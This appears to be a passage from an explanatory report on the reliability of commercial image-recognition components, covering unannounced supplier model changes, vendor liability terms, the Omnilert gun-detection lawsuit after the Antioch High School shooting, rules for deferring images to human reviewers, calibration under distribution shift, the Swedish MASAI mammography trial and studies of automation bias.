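All of this testing applies only to one version of a component. Many products send their images to a supplier's online service, which returns labels with confidence scores, and the supplier can replace the network behind the service at any time. For *Losing Confidence in Quality* (2019), Cummaudo and colleagues sent the same images to three commercial vision services over 11 months and found that the labels and scores changed without notice to customers.

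A change in scores can do as much damage as a change in labels. Suppose a product acts on any detection that scores at least 0.7. If a new network gives 0.66 to pictures that used to get 0.74, the product stops acting on them, even though the label is the same and the new network may be more accurate overall.

A later audit, *HAPI* (Chen and colleagues, 2022), tracked commercial services for images, speech and text from 2020 to 2022. Several became less accurate on some test datasets. Some errors shifted from one kind of input to another while average accuracy stayed steady.

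Customers can detect changes like these cheaply by sending the service the same set of images every week and comparing its answers with the earlier ones. Nobody has to label the images. If the service normally gives the same answer to the same image, one different answer shows that something has changed. A set of 299 images drawn at random from the customer's own footage gives a 95% chance of noticing a change that affects 1% of such images.

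It is harder to tell whether the change made the system worse. Suppose 40 answers differ, and a reviewer finds 24 worse and 16 better. If neither version were better overall, a split at least that uneven would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time, so the customer would need to test more images before complaining. It would help if the contract required the supplier to announce each new version and keep the old one running while the customer tests the new one.

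### What suppliers' terms promise

Vendors can promise much less than that in their published terms. DeepAlert, which supplies alerts from security cameras, accepts no liability for any loss from using its system or relying on its information. Customers are responsible for obeying surveillance laws and regularly reviewing the system's settings. DeepAlert can change this disclaimer by posting a new one, so the legal terms, like the software, can change after purchase.

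Siemens goes further in an addendum for security products, which are probably gunshot detectors rather than cameras. It does not promise that the products will detect any threat or prevent any crime, whatever its representatives said earlier. A customer who bought the product because of a salesperson's promise would have a hard time enforcing that promise.

Two sets of terms are too few to show what is normal in the industry, and a large customer can negotiate its own. There is a reasonable case for disclaimers, because the supplier doesn't control where the cameras point, how dirty the lenses are or how quickly staff respond, and a single lawsuit over a death could cost more than the supplier earned from the customer. But a blanket disclaimer also covers failures that the supplier could have prevented, and it leaves the customer responsible for errors in software it cannot inspect. Terms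 that require the customer to check every alert can have the same effect, because the supplier can blame a harmful false alarm on the person who confirmed it.

An acceptance test would give the school and the vendor something narrower to agree on. Before paying, the school could have someone carry a replica gun along 59 different routes through the building. If the system raised an alert every time, the school could be 95% confident that it would miss fewer than 5% of such walks. The school would also discover areas that no camera covers. The test would probably have to take place without students, so it would provide little evidence of how the system performs in a crowded cafeteria.

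Some protection comes from outside the commercial contract. Omnilert (2025) announced in March that the US Department of Homeland Security had approved its gun detector under the SAFETY Act, a 2002 law meant to encourage anti-terrorism technology. According to the company, the approval protects its customers from liability after a terrorist attack. It may not help a school after a shooting that isn't terrorism.

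### The Antioch High School lawsuit

A case in Tennessee may show how much a supplier's public promises count when its detector raises no alarm. Gizmodo reported in *School's AI Gun Detector Failed to Detect Gun in Nashville School Shooting* that the Nashville school district agreed in 2023 to a two-year, $1 million contract for Omnilert's gun detection system. The system raised no alert before a 17-year-old student opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School on January 22, 2025. He killed a 16-year-old girl, wounded two other students and then killed himself.

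One of the wounded students, Antonyous Henin, sued on May 1, 2026. NewsChannel 5's *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection company* names the defendants as Omnilert and System Integrations, which installed the system. Henin accuses Omnilert of product liability, negligent misrepresentation and breaking Tennessee's consumer protection law, and accuses System Integrations of negligence. He wants a jury trial, compensation, and triple damages under the consumer law.

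Omnilert says its software never had a chance to detect the gun. In a statement to WPLN News for *He survived the Antioch High shooting*, it said the school ran detection on about a quarter of its cameras. Only one of these was in the cafeteria, and it pointed at a different part of the room. Omnilert adds that a person watching the same camera couldn't have seen the gun either, and that the district chose which cameras to use. After the shooting, the same camera raised an alert about guns that police officers had drawn.

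District officials instead said that the shooter was too far from the cameras, as CNN's Musa reported. Security Business' *Legal Brief* (2026) attributes this explanation to Omnilert, but the company itself said that the gun was out of view.

The difference matters because the chance of an alert is a product:

$$P(\text{alert}) = P(\text{gun in view}) \times P(\text{alert} \mid \text{gun in view}),$$

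where "in view" means in view of a camera that runs detection. If 30% of attacks came into view and the component detected 90% of those, the system would raise an alert in 27% of attacks. Omnilert's account puts the failure in the first factor, which depends on the cameras. If the gun was in the picture but too small to recognise, the failure was in the second factor, and the component missed it. The police officers' guns show that the software was running and could detect some weapons. They don't show that it would have detected one student's handgun across a crowded room.

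Henin relies largely on what Omnilert advertised, so his case depends less on this question than it might seem. According to the complaint, the company promised to detect guns "before a shot is fired" and offered "unparalleled reliability". Futurism's *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble* quotes another passage, in which Omnilert claimed that such technology could have mitigated or prevented the shooting at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School in Florida. A brochure for Omnilert's *Gun Detect* has the slogan "Stop gun violence before it begins".

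NDTV reports that the complaint also alleges Omnilert knew, or should have known, that detection depends on camera placement, distance, angle, lighting and visibility. Bishoy Fam, one of Henin's lawyers, told NewsChannel 5 that the company sold the system with no warning that it might fail (*Antioch High shooting survivor sues AI gun detection companies*). According to Security Business, a failure-to-warn claim can succeed even if the software worked as designed.

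Omnilert's defence fits badly with its advertising. The company believes that the gun was hidden until the shooter reached the cafeteria and started firing. If so, even a perfect detector on every camera could not have raised an alert before the first shot. The system can deliver what Omnilert advertises only if an attacker shows the gun early enough and in front of the right camera, and buyers need to know about that condition.

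The district knew which cameras it had connected, and a camera obviously doesn't record what is behind it, so Omnilert can argue that it didn't need to warn the district. It may also argue that Henin neither bought the system nor relied on its advertising. But this could also work against Omnilert, because a student never agreed to a disclaimer in the school's commercial contract.

Henin's lawyers also allege that after the shooting Omnilert removed phrases such as "saves lives" and "unparalleled reliability" from its website, and added that the system could produce false alerts and needed human verification to reduce them. The jury may never hear about these changes. Security Business notes that courts generally don't accept later improvements as proof of liability, because companies might otherwise avoid making them. The new warning concerns false alarms, not misses, so it would not have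 covered what happened at Antioch.

The claim against System Integrations raises the question of who must ensure that the cameras cover the room. The complaint blames the installer's configuration and testing, while Omnilert blames the district's choice of cameras. According to Nashville Scene, the parents of the girl who died have sued the district and the city government, partly over the detection failure. The district has since added Omnilert's software to more cameras and installed another company's weapons detectors in all its middle and high schools.

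WPLN News reported that Omnilert had not yet filed an answer in Henin's case, and in September 2026 Security Business still described the outcome as open. Omnilert is also a defendant in a separate lawsuit over the Baltimore County false alarm, according to *Omnilert Litigation* by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law.

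## Deciding which images go to a person

Even a well-tested component gets some images wrong, and few organisations can afford to have a person check every image. Many products therefore use deferral, in which the component handles most images automatically and sends the rest to a reviewer. The reviewer can correct only the errors in the images they receive, so the effectiveness of review depends heavily on how the product selects those images.

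### Comparing the cost of an error with the cost of review

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, trace the idea of letting a classifier decline to answer to a 1957 paper by C. K. Chow, who was working on machines that read printed characters. Chow's rule compares two costs. Suppose an error costs $L$, a review costs $c$, and the component's answer has a chance $p$ of being right. Acting on the answer costs $(1-p)L$ on average, so the operator should send the image to a person when

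$$(1-p)L > c, \quad \text{which means} \quad p < 1 - \frac{c}{L}.$$

If a review costs 50 cents and an error costs 10 dollars, every image with less than a 95% chance of a right answer goes to a person.

A gun detector needs two thresholds, because a miss costs far more than a false alarm. Suppose, for illustration, that a review costs 1 dollar, a false alarm that brings the police costs 1,000 dollars, and a miss costs 1 million dollars. Review is then the cheapest option whenever the chance of a gun is between one in a million and 99.9%. That fits the suppliers' practice of having a person check even high-scoring detections. Dumitru and Spînu's system discards everything that scores below 0.7, which fits less well unless a detection just under that score has less than a one-in-a-million chance of being a gun.

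The rule also assumes that $p$ is a real probability, and a confidence score may not be one. A component is calibrated if its scores match its results, so that about 90% of the answers with a score of 0.9 are right. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error. Testers sort the answers into groups $S_b$ with similar scores and average the gap between each group's accuracy and its mean confidence:

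$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{|S_b|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(S_b) - \text{conf}(S_b)\bigr|.$$

An error of 0.4 means that confidence and accuracy differ by 40 percentage points on average.

### Allowing for the reviewer's errors

In its simple form, Chow's rule treats the reviewer as always right. Learning to defer drops that assumption. If $e_c(x)$ is the chance that the component is wrong about image $x$ and $e_r(x)$ is the chance that the reviewer is, the image should go to the reviewer when

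$$e_c(x) - e_r(x) > \frac{c}{L}.$$

If reviewing an image costs 5% as much as an error, review is worthwhile only when it lowers the chance of error by more than 5 percentage points. On a foggy picture, the component might be wrong 30% of the time and the reviewer 28%, so review would lower it by only 2 points. On a clear picture of an unusual object, the component might be wrong 8% of the time and the reviewer 1%, so review is worthwhile. A rule based on confidence alone would choose the foggy picture first. This matters because images that are hard for a component are sometimes hard for people too, as the low-contrast photographs in Hu and colleagues' experiment were.

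Learning such a rule requires images with both the correct label and the reviewers' answers. Developers train the component together with a part that decides whether the component or a reviewer handles each image, and training penalises errors by whichever one handled the image. The learned rule depends on the reviewers in the training data. New staff, longer shifts or less time per image can change $e_r$ even if the images stay the same. Showing reviewers the component's answer can also change it, since people sometimes follow wrong advice.

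### Deferring the least confident images

Reviewers can look at only so many images a day, so operators often start from the size of the queue and not from costs. Selective classification accepts every answer whose confidence score is at least some threshold and defers the others. If the component accepts $n$ of $N$ images and gets $w$ of those $n$ wrong, then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{n}{N}, \qquad \text{error rate on accepted images} = \frac{w}{n}.$$

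Lowering coverage usually lowers the error rate, at the price of more review.

To decide which images go to a person, the scores only have to rank right answers above wrong ones; they don't have to be probabilities. With a perfect ranking, a component that is right on 95% of images could accept 95% of them without error. Rabanser and Papernot attribute the shortfall from this ideal to five causes: truly ambiguous images, a model too weak for the task, scores that rank images in the wrong order, the limited size of the test set, and a last group that includes distribution shift.

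Their analysis also explains why temperature scaling, a popular fix, does little to improve deferral. It divides a network's raw scores by a single number, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on a set of labelled images. This can help with Chow's rule, which depends on the level of the score. But it rarely changes how the images rank by confidence, so the least confident fifth contains nearly the same images as before.

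An operator can choose the threshold to limit the error rate among accepted images. *ShiftGuard* (2026) describes an algorithm by Geifman and El-Yaniv that does this with the same kind of binomial statistics as an acceptance test. If a component accepts 8,000 labelled test images and gets 100 wrong, the measured error rate is 1.25%, and the operator can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1.5%. An operator who tries many thresholds and keeps the best needs a wider margin of error. The limit holds only for images like the ones in the test.

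### How a shift can leave the queue unchanged

In a hypothetical example, a component processes 10,000 images a day and misreads 500. The operator sends the 2,000 images the component is least confident about to people, who, for simplicity, correct every error they receive. Then the images change because the weather changes or the customer installs new cameras, and the component misreads 1,000 a day.

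| | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Images misread | 500 | 1,000 |
| Errors among the 2,000 images sent to people | 400 | 500 |
| Errors among the 8,000 automatic decisions | 100 | 500 |
| Error rate of the automatic decisions | 1.25% | 6.25% |

The component's error rate has doubled, but the error rate of the automatic decisions has increased fivefold, because confidence has also become a worse guide to which answers are wrong. Before the shift, 80% of the errors reached a person, and afterwards only half did.

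The reviewers are unlikely to notice the drop in accuracy. Their queue still contains 2,000 images, because the rule always sends them the fifth of images with the lowest confidence scores. The share of wrong answers in the queue has risen from 20% to 25%, which they could easily mistake for normal weekly variation. Sending every image below a fixed confidence threshold would warn them by making the queue longer, but only if the scores fell along with the accuracy.

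### Conformal prediction

Instead of one answer with a score, conformal prediction returns a set of possible labels and a guarantee about how often the set contains the right one. The common version works as follows:

1. Developers set aside $n$ labelled images that played no part in training. For each one, they compute $1$ minus the score that the component gave to the correct label. A large value means that the component did badly on that image.
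2. They sort these values and take the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, counting from the smallest. This is the calibration quantile, $\hat{q}$. The permitted failure rate is $\alpha$, for instance 5%.
3. For a new image, the component returns every label whose score is at least $1-\hat{q}$.

With 999 images and $\alpha$ at 5%, $\hat{q}$ is the 950th value. If that value is 0.85, the set includes every label that scores at least 0.15. An image that scores 0.6 for "dog", 0.3 for "wolf" and 0.1 for "fox" produces the set {dog, wolf}. A product could act when the set contains exactly one label and send all other images to a person.

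The guarantee is

$$P\bigl(\text{the set contains the right label}\bigr) \ge 1 - \alpha,$$

and the argument for it is short. If the new image comes from the same source as the 999 others, its own value is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least a 95% chance of being among the lowest 950, in which case the right label is in the set. Nothing in this argument requires the component to be accurate or calibrated. A poor component simply returns large sets.

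The 95% guarantee is weak for routing because it is an average over all images. If half of the images get a single label, up to 10% of those labels could be wrong without breaking the guarantee, because every failure could fall in that half. The guarantee also no longer applies after a distribution shift, when the new image is not equally likely to take any place in the ranking.

### Why confident errors get through

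Suppose a classifier gives two photographs a score of 0.99 and is wrong about one of them. A threshold on that score sends either both photographs to a person or neither, so catching the error means reviewing every picture that scores 0.99, which may be most of them. Rescaling the score doesn't separate the two pictures, and neither does conformal prediction, which returns a single label for each. Goodfellow and colleagues' image of a panda, which a classifier confidently labelled a gibbon, would escape review under almost any such rule.

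*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) describes the problem geometrically. One widely used network summarises each picture as 768 numbers before it produces an answer, and the confidence score reduces them to one. For any given picture, small changes to the 768 numbers affect the score noticeably in only one direction. Small changes in the other 767 directions leave it almost the same, though they may separate a misread picture from a correctly read one.

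Detectors of unfamiliar inputs use the discarded information. They compare an image's internal numbers with those of the training images and flag the image if the distance is large. The method assumes that unfamiliar images are the ones the component gets wrong. That assumption failed when SMIRK's anomaly detector rejected correct detections of the construction worker.

Shin and Kim compared 19 existing methods on photographs with artificial distortions, on natural photographs chosen because they fool classifiers, and on drawings and other renditions. Each percentage below is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores better than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

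| Method | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary confidence score | 85.4% | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| Distance to similar training images (Deep kNN) | 49.4% | 52.5% | 68.4% |
| Agreement with neighbours of the same class (TrustScore) | 82.6% | 83.6% | 80.7% |
| Shin and Kim's combination | 85.5% | 85.8% | 84.1% |

The detectors built for unfamiliar inputs did worse than plain confidence on all three networks, in some cases much worse. They can still be useful, since an operator may want to know that a camera is sending pictures of something no label covers, but that is a different task from finding wrong answers. *ShiftGuard* likewise notes that simple confidence scores have repeatedly been hard to beat in large comparisons when the classifier is well trained.

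Shin and Kim's method measures how unusual an image is for the class the network chose, using only what remains of the network's internal values after removing the main patterns of variation between images. It then combines this measure with the confidence score. The combination matched or beat confidence alone in 382 of 385 test conditions across five networks, but the average gains in the paper's table are all below one percentage point. Shin and Kim acknowledge that the method can't catch an error when the image looks like a typical member of the wrong class.

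### Measurements under shift

The invented example may be too optimistic. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers, on four collections of satellite and aerial pictures. They trained a small classifier on each encoder's output, then added synthetic cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the pictures at five strengths.

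On clean pictures, average accuracy was 84% and the confidence scores were well calibrated. Medium cloud cut accuracy to 34% and the heaviest cloud cut it to 15%, but confidence fell much less. Under the heaviest cloud, calibration error ranged from 0.32 to 0.82, depending on the encoder.

The researchers also tested deferral directly, by removing the least confident 10% of images and measuring how much accuracy improved on the rest. The improvement shrank to zero as damage to the images increased. At that point, sending the least confident images to a person catches no more errors than sending the same number picked at random. For the most overconfident encoders, removing the least confident images lowered accuracy, because the encoders were right more often on those images than on the rest.

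Standard repairs didn't solve this. For the encoders trained on satellite and aerial pictures, temperature scaling raised the calibration error under medium cloud from 0.400 to 0.403. Averaging five classifiers helped only partly. A different type of classifier roughly halved the error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean pictures. Choosing the best-calibrated encoder in advance wouldn't have worked either, because the ranking on clean pictures barely predicted the ranking under medium cloud.

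The heaviest setting covers the whole picture with cloud, so a person might not be able to read it either, and it would be sensible to wait for another picture. The clouds were synthetic, and the researchers never retrained the encoders themselves, which might have changed the results. But the ordering of right and wrong answers also got considerably worse under motion blur, which does much less damage. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) reports a similar trend on distorted photographs, and also cites a natural test case in which cancer detection images come from a different hospital system. It reports that selective classifiers become "over-confidently wrong" as the shift grows.

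Vision-language models answer in free text, so developers first have to obtain a confidence score. They can ask the model to state its confidence, use the probabilities of the words in its answer, or train a separate classifier on the model's internal activations.

Stated confidence can look much better after training without becoming much more useful. *VL-Calibration* trains a model to state confidence levels that match its accuracy. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) found that this method cut the calibration error of a model with 4 billion parameters from 0.432 to 0.116. But a score for how well the model's confidence followed the quality of its reasoning was already low and fell slightly, from 0.059 to 0.053. The link was weakest for the part of the reasoning that describes the picture.

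A model can be well calibrated even if its confidence doesn't help a reviewer choose which pictures to check, because calibration is a property of averages. For example, a model that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence on every picture is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for choosing among them. Confidence that depends only weakly on the picture is a serious problem because many errors start with misreading the picture. In a manual review of samples for *VL-Calibration* (2026), invented or misperceived visual details were the main source of confident wrong answers.

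The probabilities of the words in an answer aren't necessarily better. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues measured how well standard scores separated right from wrong answers once a model had recognised the thing in the picture. A random ordering got 29.6, the model's confidence in its answer got 30.0, and a classifier trained on internal numbers from before the model had answered got 62.7. The questions were factual ones about plants, animals, celebrities and landmarks, mostly on clear pictures, so confidence failed even without a shift in image quality.

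The gap between 30.0 and 62.7 suggests that the models contain information about their errors that their confidence scores don't reflect. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) makes the same claim for two small models on degraded images, where temperature scaling again failed to help. A school or shop that buys a closed product can't access this information and generally has to rely on the supplier's scores.

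### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence that routing can work comes from breast cancer screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, although radiologists are in short supply. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could select the mammograms that needed two readers.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women, between April 2021 and December 2022, to standard double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, the software gave each scan a risk score. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that one radiologist read scans with a low or intermediate score and two read those with a high score. The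 software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to Lund University.

Radiologists in the AI group made 61,248 readings, compared with 109,692 in the control group, a reduction of 44.2% (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), or about 1.2 readings per woman instead of 2.1. The AI group still had more cancers detected, 6.4 per 1,000 women against 5.0, according to an expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women had found a smaller difference, 6.1 against 5.1, which narrowly missed statistical significance, as the review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out.

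Some cancers found at screening might never have caused harm, so finding more doesn't prove a benefit. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, those that screening didn't detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. Gommers and colleagues found 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group (roughly 82 women) and 1.76 per 1,000 in the control group (roughly 93).

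The ratio of the two interval cancer rates is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the top of the interval is just below that limit. The result therefore shows that AI-supported reading was not much worse, but it doesn't establish that AI reduced interval cancers.

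Screening caught 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group, a statistically significant difference. It correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups, so the extra detections did not come from recalling many more healthy women.

### What carries over from mammography

In the MASAI trial, a radiologist read every scan, so one trained person still had a chance to find a cancer that the software had wrongly given a low score. No one checks the 8,000 automatic decisions in the invented example or the video frames that a gun detector discards. The trial is good evidence for using a score to give some images more human attention than others, but it provides little support for using one to remove people from most decisions.

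It is also hard to say how much of the improvement came from the routing, because the software both chose the number of readers and marked suspicious areas, and the comparison with ordinary double reading measures the two effects together. The marks may have helped radiologists find the extra cancers while the routing saved time. In another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read every scan without the software's results, and a high AI score sent the scan to a joint discussion even if neither had selected it. This also improved on conventional reading, but by adding human review where the software and the radiologists disagreed.

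Screening conditions are also unusually favourable because the images are standardised, the readers are specialists, and nobody has to decide within seconds. A hospital that changes its equipment or software could still see a shift in its images, and the trial's averages can't show whether the score repeatedly put one rare type of cancer in the low-risk group.

Interval cancers also give screening programmes a later record of what everyone missed, which most users of image recognition lack. A school or a warehouse would have to create its own record by having people check a random sample of the images that the component handled automatically. In the invented example, checking 200 of the 8,000 automatic decisions each day would be enough. A sample of that size contains two or three errors on average before the shift, and twelve or thirteen afterwards. An alarm set at seven errors would go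 off on about 1% of normal days and about 97% of days after the shift. A random sample would contain almost no rare targets such as guns, so the operator would have to stage them.

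## What human reviewers catch and what they miss

Sending an image to a person does not guarantee a right decision. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a picture shows a gun, the final answer is wrong if the component was wrong and the reviewer let its answer stand, or if the component was right and the reviewer overturned it. Let $e$ be the component's error rate, $a$ the share of its wrong answers that the reviewer accepts, and $b$ the share of its right answers that the reviewer overturns. Then

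$$P(\text{final answer wrong}) = e\,a + (1-e)\,b.$$

Suppose the component is wrong on 5% of images, and the reviewer accepts 40% of those errors and overturns 1% of the right answers. The final error rate is 2% plus 0.95%, or about 3%. If the reviewer accepted 80% of the errors instead, the final rate would be 4.95%, barely lower than the 5% without review.

### Why the two error rates don't multiply

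Testing the component and the reviewer separately and multiplying their error rates can be misleading, because it assumes that their errors are independent. If each is wrong on 5% of images, this method gives a combined error rate of 0.25%.

The shortcut leaves out the correct answers that the reviewer overturns. If a reviewer ignores the component's output and always has the last word, the final error rate is the reviewer's own 5%, the same as without the component. To do better, the reviewer has to give the component's answer some weight, but that also makes it easier to accept the component's errors.

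Multiplying the component's error rate by the reviewer's also assumes that they don't tend to err on the same images, as it does when one model checks another. Suppose that one image in ten is hard, and that each of them is wrong on 41% of the hard images and 1% of the others. Each then has an overall error rate of 5%, but both are wrong on about 1.7% of images, nearly seven times the 0.25% that multiplying gives. This is true even if their errors are unrelated among the hard images and among the others.

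Reviewers who see the component's output may judge an image differently from reviewers working alone. So $a$ and $b$ have to be measured in tests where reviewers see the component's output, including wrong outputs.

### One gun in ten million sightings

Rare targets make the reviewer's job harder still. Suppose a gun detector processes 10 million objects, one of which is a real gun, with a false alarm rate of 0.01% and a recall of 99%, better than the detectors described earlier. It would produce about 1,000 false alarms and, almost certainly, one real alert, so about one alert in 1,000 would be correct.

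If a reviewer then passes 1% of the false alarms and rejects 5% of the real alerts, ten false alarms still lead to wrongful call-outs, and the share of real guns that the whole system reports falls from 99% to 94%. The reviewer helps a great deal, but still only about one call-out in 12 is justified.

Accuracy is as poor a measure for reviewers as it is for detectors. If 99.9% of alerts are false, a reviewer who cancels every alert without looking is more accurate than a careful reviewer who is right 99% of the time.

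### People miss what they rarely see

The 5% in that example is probably too optimistic. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, describe an artificial baggage search in which the share of targets people missed was four times as high when 1% of the bags contained one as when 50% did. Professionals miss targets too. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, though rarity won't be the only reason.

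Psychologists have several explanations for why people miss rare targets. People may stop searching sooner when they expect to find nothing, or demand stronger evidence before they report a target. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute the misses mainly to drifting attention, based on an experiment with 60 people.

If a gun reviewer's miss rate also rose fourfold, from 5% to 20%, the system would report only 79% of real guns. The comparison is imperfect because a gun reviewer usually judges one object in a bounding box instead of searching a whole scene. Stopping the search too early should therefore matter less, but a habit of answering "no" could matter just as much.

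Targets can still be rare after software filters the images. Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual search at Harvard, told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that if software removed half the mammograms in a screening programme, the share with cancer would rise only from about 0.4% to 0.8%.

### Radiologists given wrong answers

Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong, measure how people respond to its errors. Researchers usually plant wrong answers among the right ones. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a scan looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its suggestions were right for the first 10 and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

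| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the AI was right | Correct ratings when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half the scans when the system's suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced readers were especially likely to follow suggestions that made a scan look more suspicious than it was.

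These figures don't give the error rate to expect in a clinic. As *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the researchers simulated the AI, and it was wrong on 12 of 40 cases. A wrong category is also not the same as a missed cancer. But the order of the cases is realistic in one respect, because a reviewer would see a run of right answers followed by many wrong ones if a reliable component met a distribution shift.

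A British experiment with a commercial product compared the same readers with and without AI. Ten readers from the national screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience according to Taib, Partridge and colleagues, in *Automation bias in action*, judged 60 cases alone and again six weeks later with the software's marks on the images. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports the results:

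- On cancers that the software had missed, the median share that readers caught fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.
- On healthy women whom the software had wrongly flagged, the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%.

The second result is surprising because a false alarm from the software apparently made readers less likely to raise one themselves. Readers may have become more reluctant to call any woman back when they had AI support, which would explain both results. Or low scores on some of the software's marks may have reassured the readers. In one normal scan, the software gave its marks scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers flagged that scan when working alone, and two did so with the software.

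Eye tracking showed that readers also looked slightly less closely at cancers the software had missed, with 0.44 fixations a second instead of 0.47. This change is small compared with the 32-point drop, so most of the harm may have come from how readers judged what they saw.

The software was wrong on 28 of the 60 cases because the researchers chose cases to include many of its errors. It would make far fewer errors in a clinic. Still, the first result is discouraging for anyone who expects people to catch what a component misses. The readers could see the whole image, unlike reviewers of gun detections, yet they caught far fewer of the targets the software missed than they had without its help.

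False alarms can mislead people too. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged brain scans with and without AI. When the software marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 7 of 30 readings as unremarkable, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers gave that rating to 19 of 30 both times. Each group seems to have had only three readers, so this is weak evidence that experience gives complete protection.

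### Pathologists with ten seconds

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue pictures. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with a real AI system that was very accurate on about half the pictures. They had a 10-second countdown for half the pictures in each round.

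With the AI's help, the experts' mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But some genetic tests depend on whether a sample contains at least 25% tumour cells, and more of the AI-led changes across that threshold were wrong than right. In 38 of the 560 assessments, an expert who had been on the right side of it when working alone moved to the wrong side, in agreement with the AI. In 29, an expert moved from the wrong side to the right one.

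The 38 cases are 7% of all assessments, including those where the AI was right. The formula uses the share of the AI's errors that experts accepted, which must be higher. But no group repeated the task without AI, so in some of the 38 cases the experts may have changed their minds anyway.

Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, with 19 in each condition. The estimates in them were off by an average of 27.8 points under the countdown and 19.4 without it, but with so few cases and such widely spread errors, this difference could easily be chance. There is firmer evidence that experts relied more on the AI under time pressure. On a scale from 0 (ignoring its estimate) to 1 (adopting it), their average rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant difference.

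This matters for reviewers who have only seconds to look at an alert. Ten seconds is longer than the 3 to 5 seconds that ZeroEyes advertises for detection alerts, including the human check.

### Cadets and the public

Training might make people less likely to follow a wrong suggestion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Each person had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile, based on the shape of its wings and tail. They then got advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

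In the easier rounds, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials with AI advice, compared with 9.0% for the public. In trials where the advice was wrong, the estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove military training explains the difference between the cadets and the public. The cadets knew more about AI, and the public took the test three years earlier. The public also got only 52% of the practice aircraft right, about what guessing would produce, while the cadets got 77%. Someone who is guessing has little reason to resist advice. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but that may not fully correct for this gap in accuracy.

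They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure probably overstates how often people did so. The number of trials suggests that they included those where the advice matched the person's first answer, so someone who was right from the start and didn't switch would count as having rejected the advice.

### Experts doing their own work

The evidence of automation bias is much weaker in studies where experts did realistic work. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. All four had experts doing tasks from their own work. Many of the nine used paid online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, on tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend.

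This is a good reason not to apply results from online workers to radiologists, but it doesn't account for the results of the mammography experiments, where qualified people did something close to their normal job. Those experiments still lacked real patients, and readers may take more care when a mistake could harm someone. Ziadeh and Knoche also note that searching images is tiring, which can lead people to look only at what the AI has highlighted.

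The best readers do not always benefit from help, either. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) cites an analysis of older computer aids for mammography. The aids raised the share of cancers caught by 1.6 percentage points for the readers who were worst at telling cancers from healthy tissue, but lowered it by 14.5 points for the six who were best.

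Readers can become much worse at catching the cancers that software misses and still get better results overall, like those in the Swedish MASAI trial. Suppose software misses 10% of cancers and, as in the British experiment, lowers the share of those that readers catch by 32 percentage points. That reduces the overall share of cancers caught by 3.2 points. Overall detection still improves if the software raises the share caught among the other 90% by more than about 3.6 points. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* describes a study in which AI support made radiologists more accurate, though they spent less time looking at the parts of the breast that it hadn't flagged.

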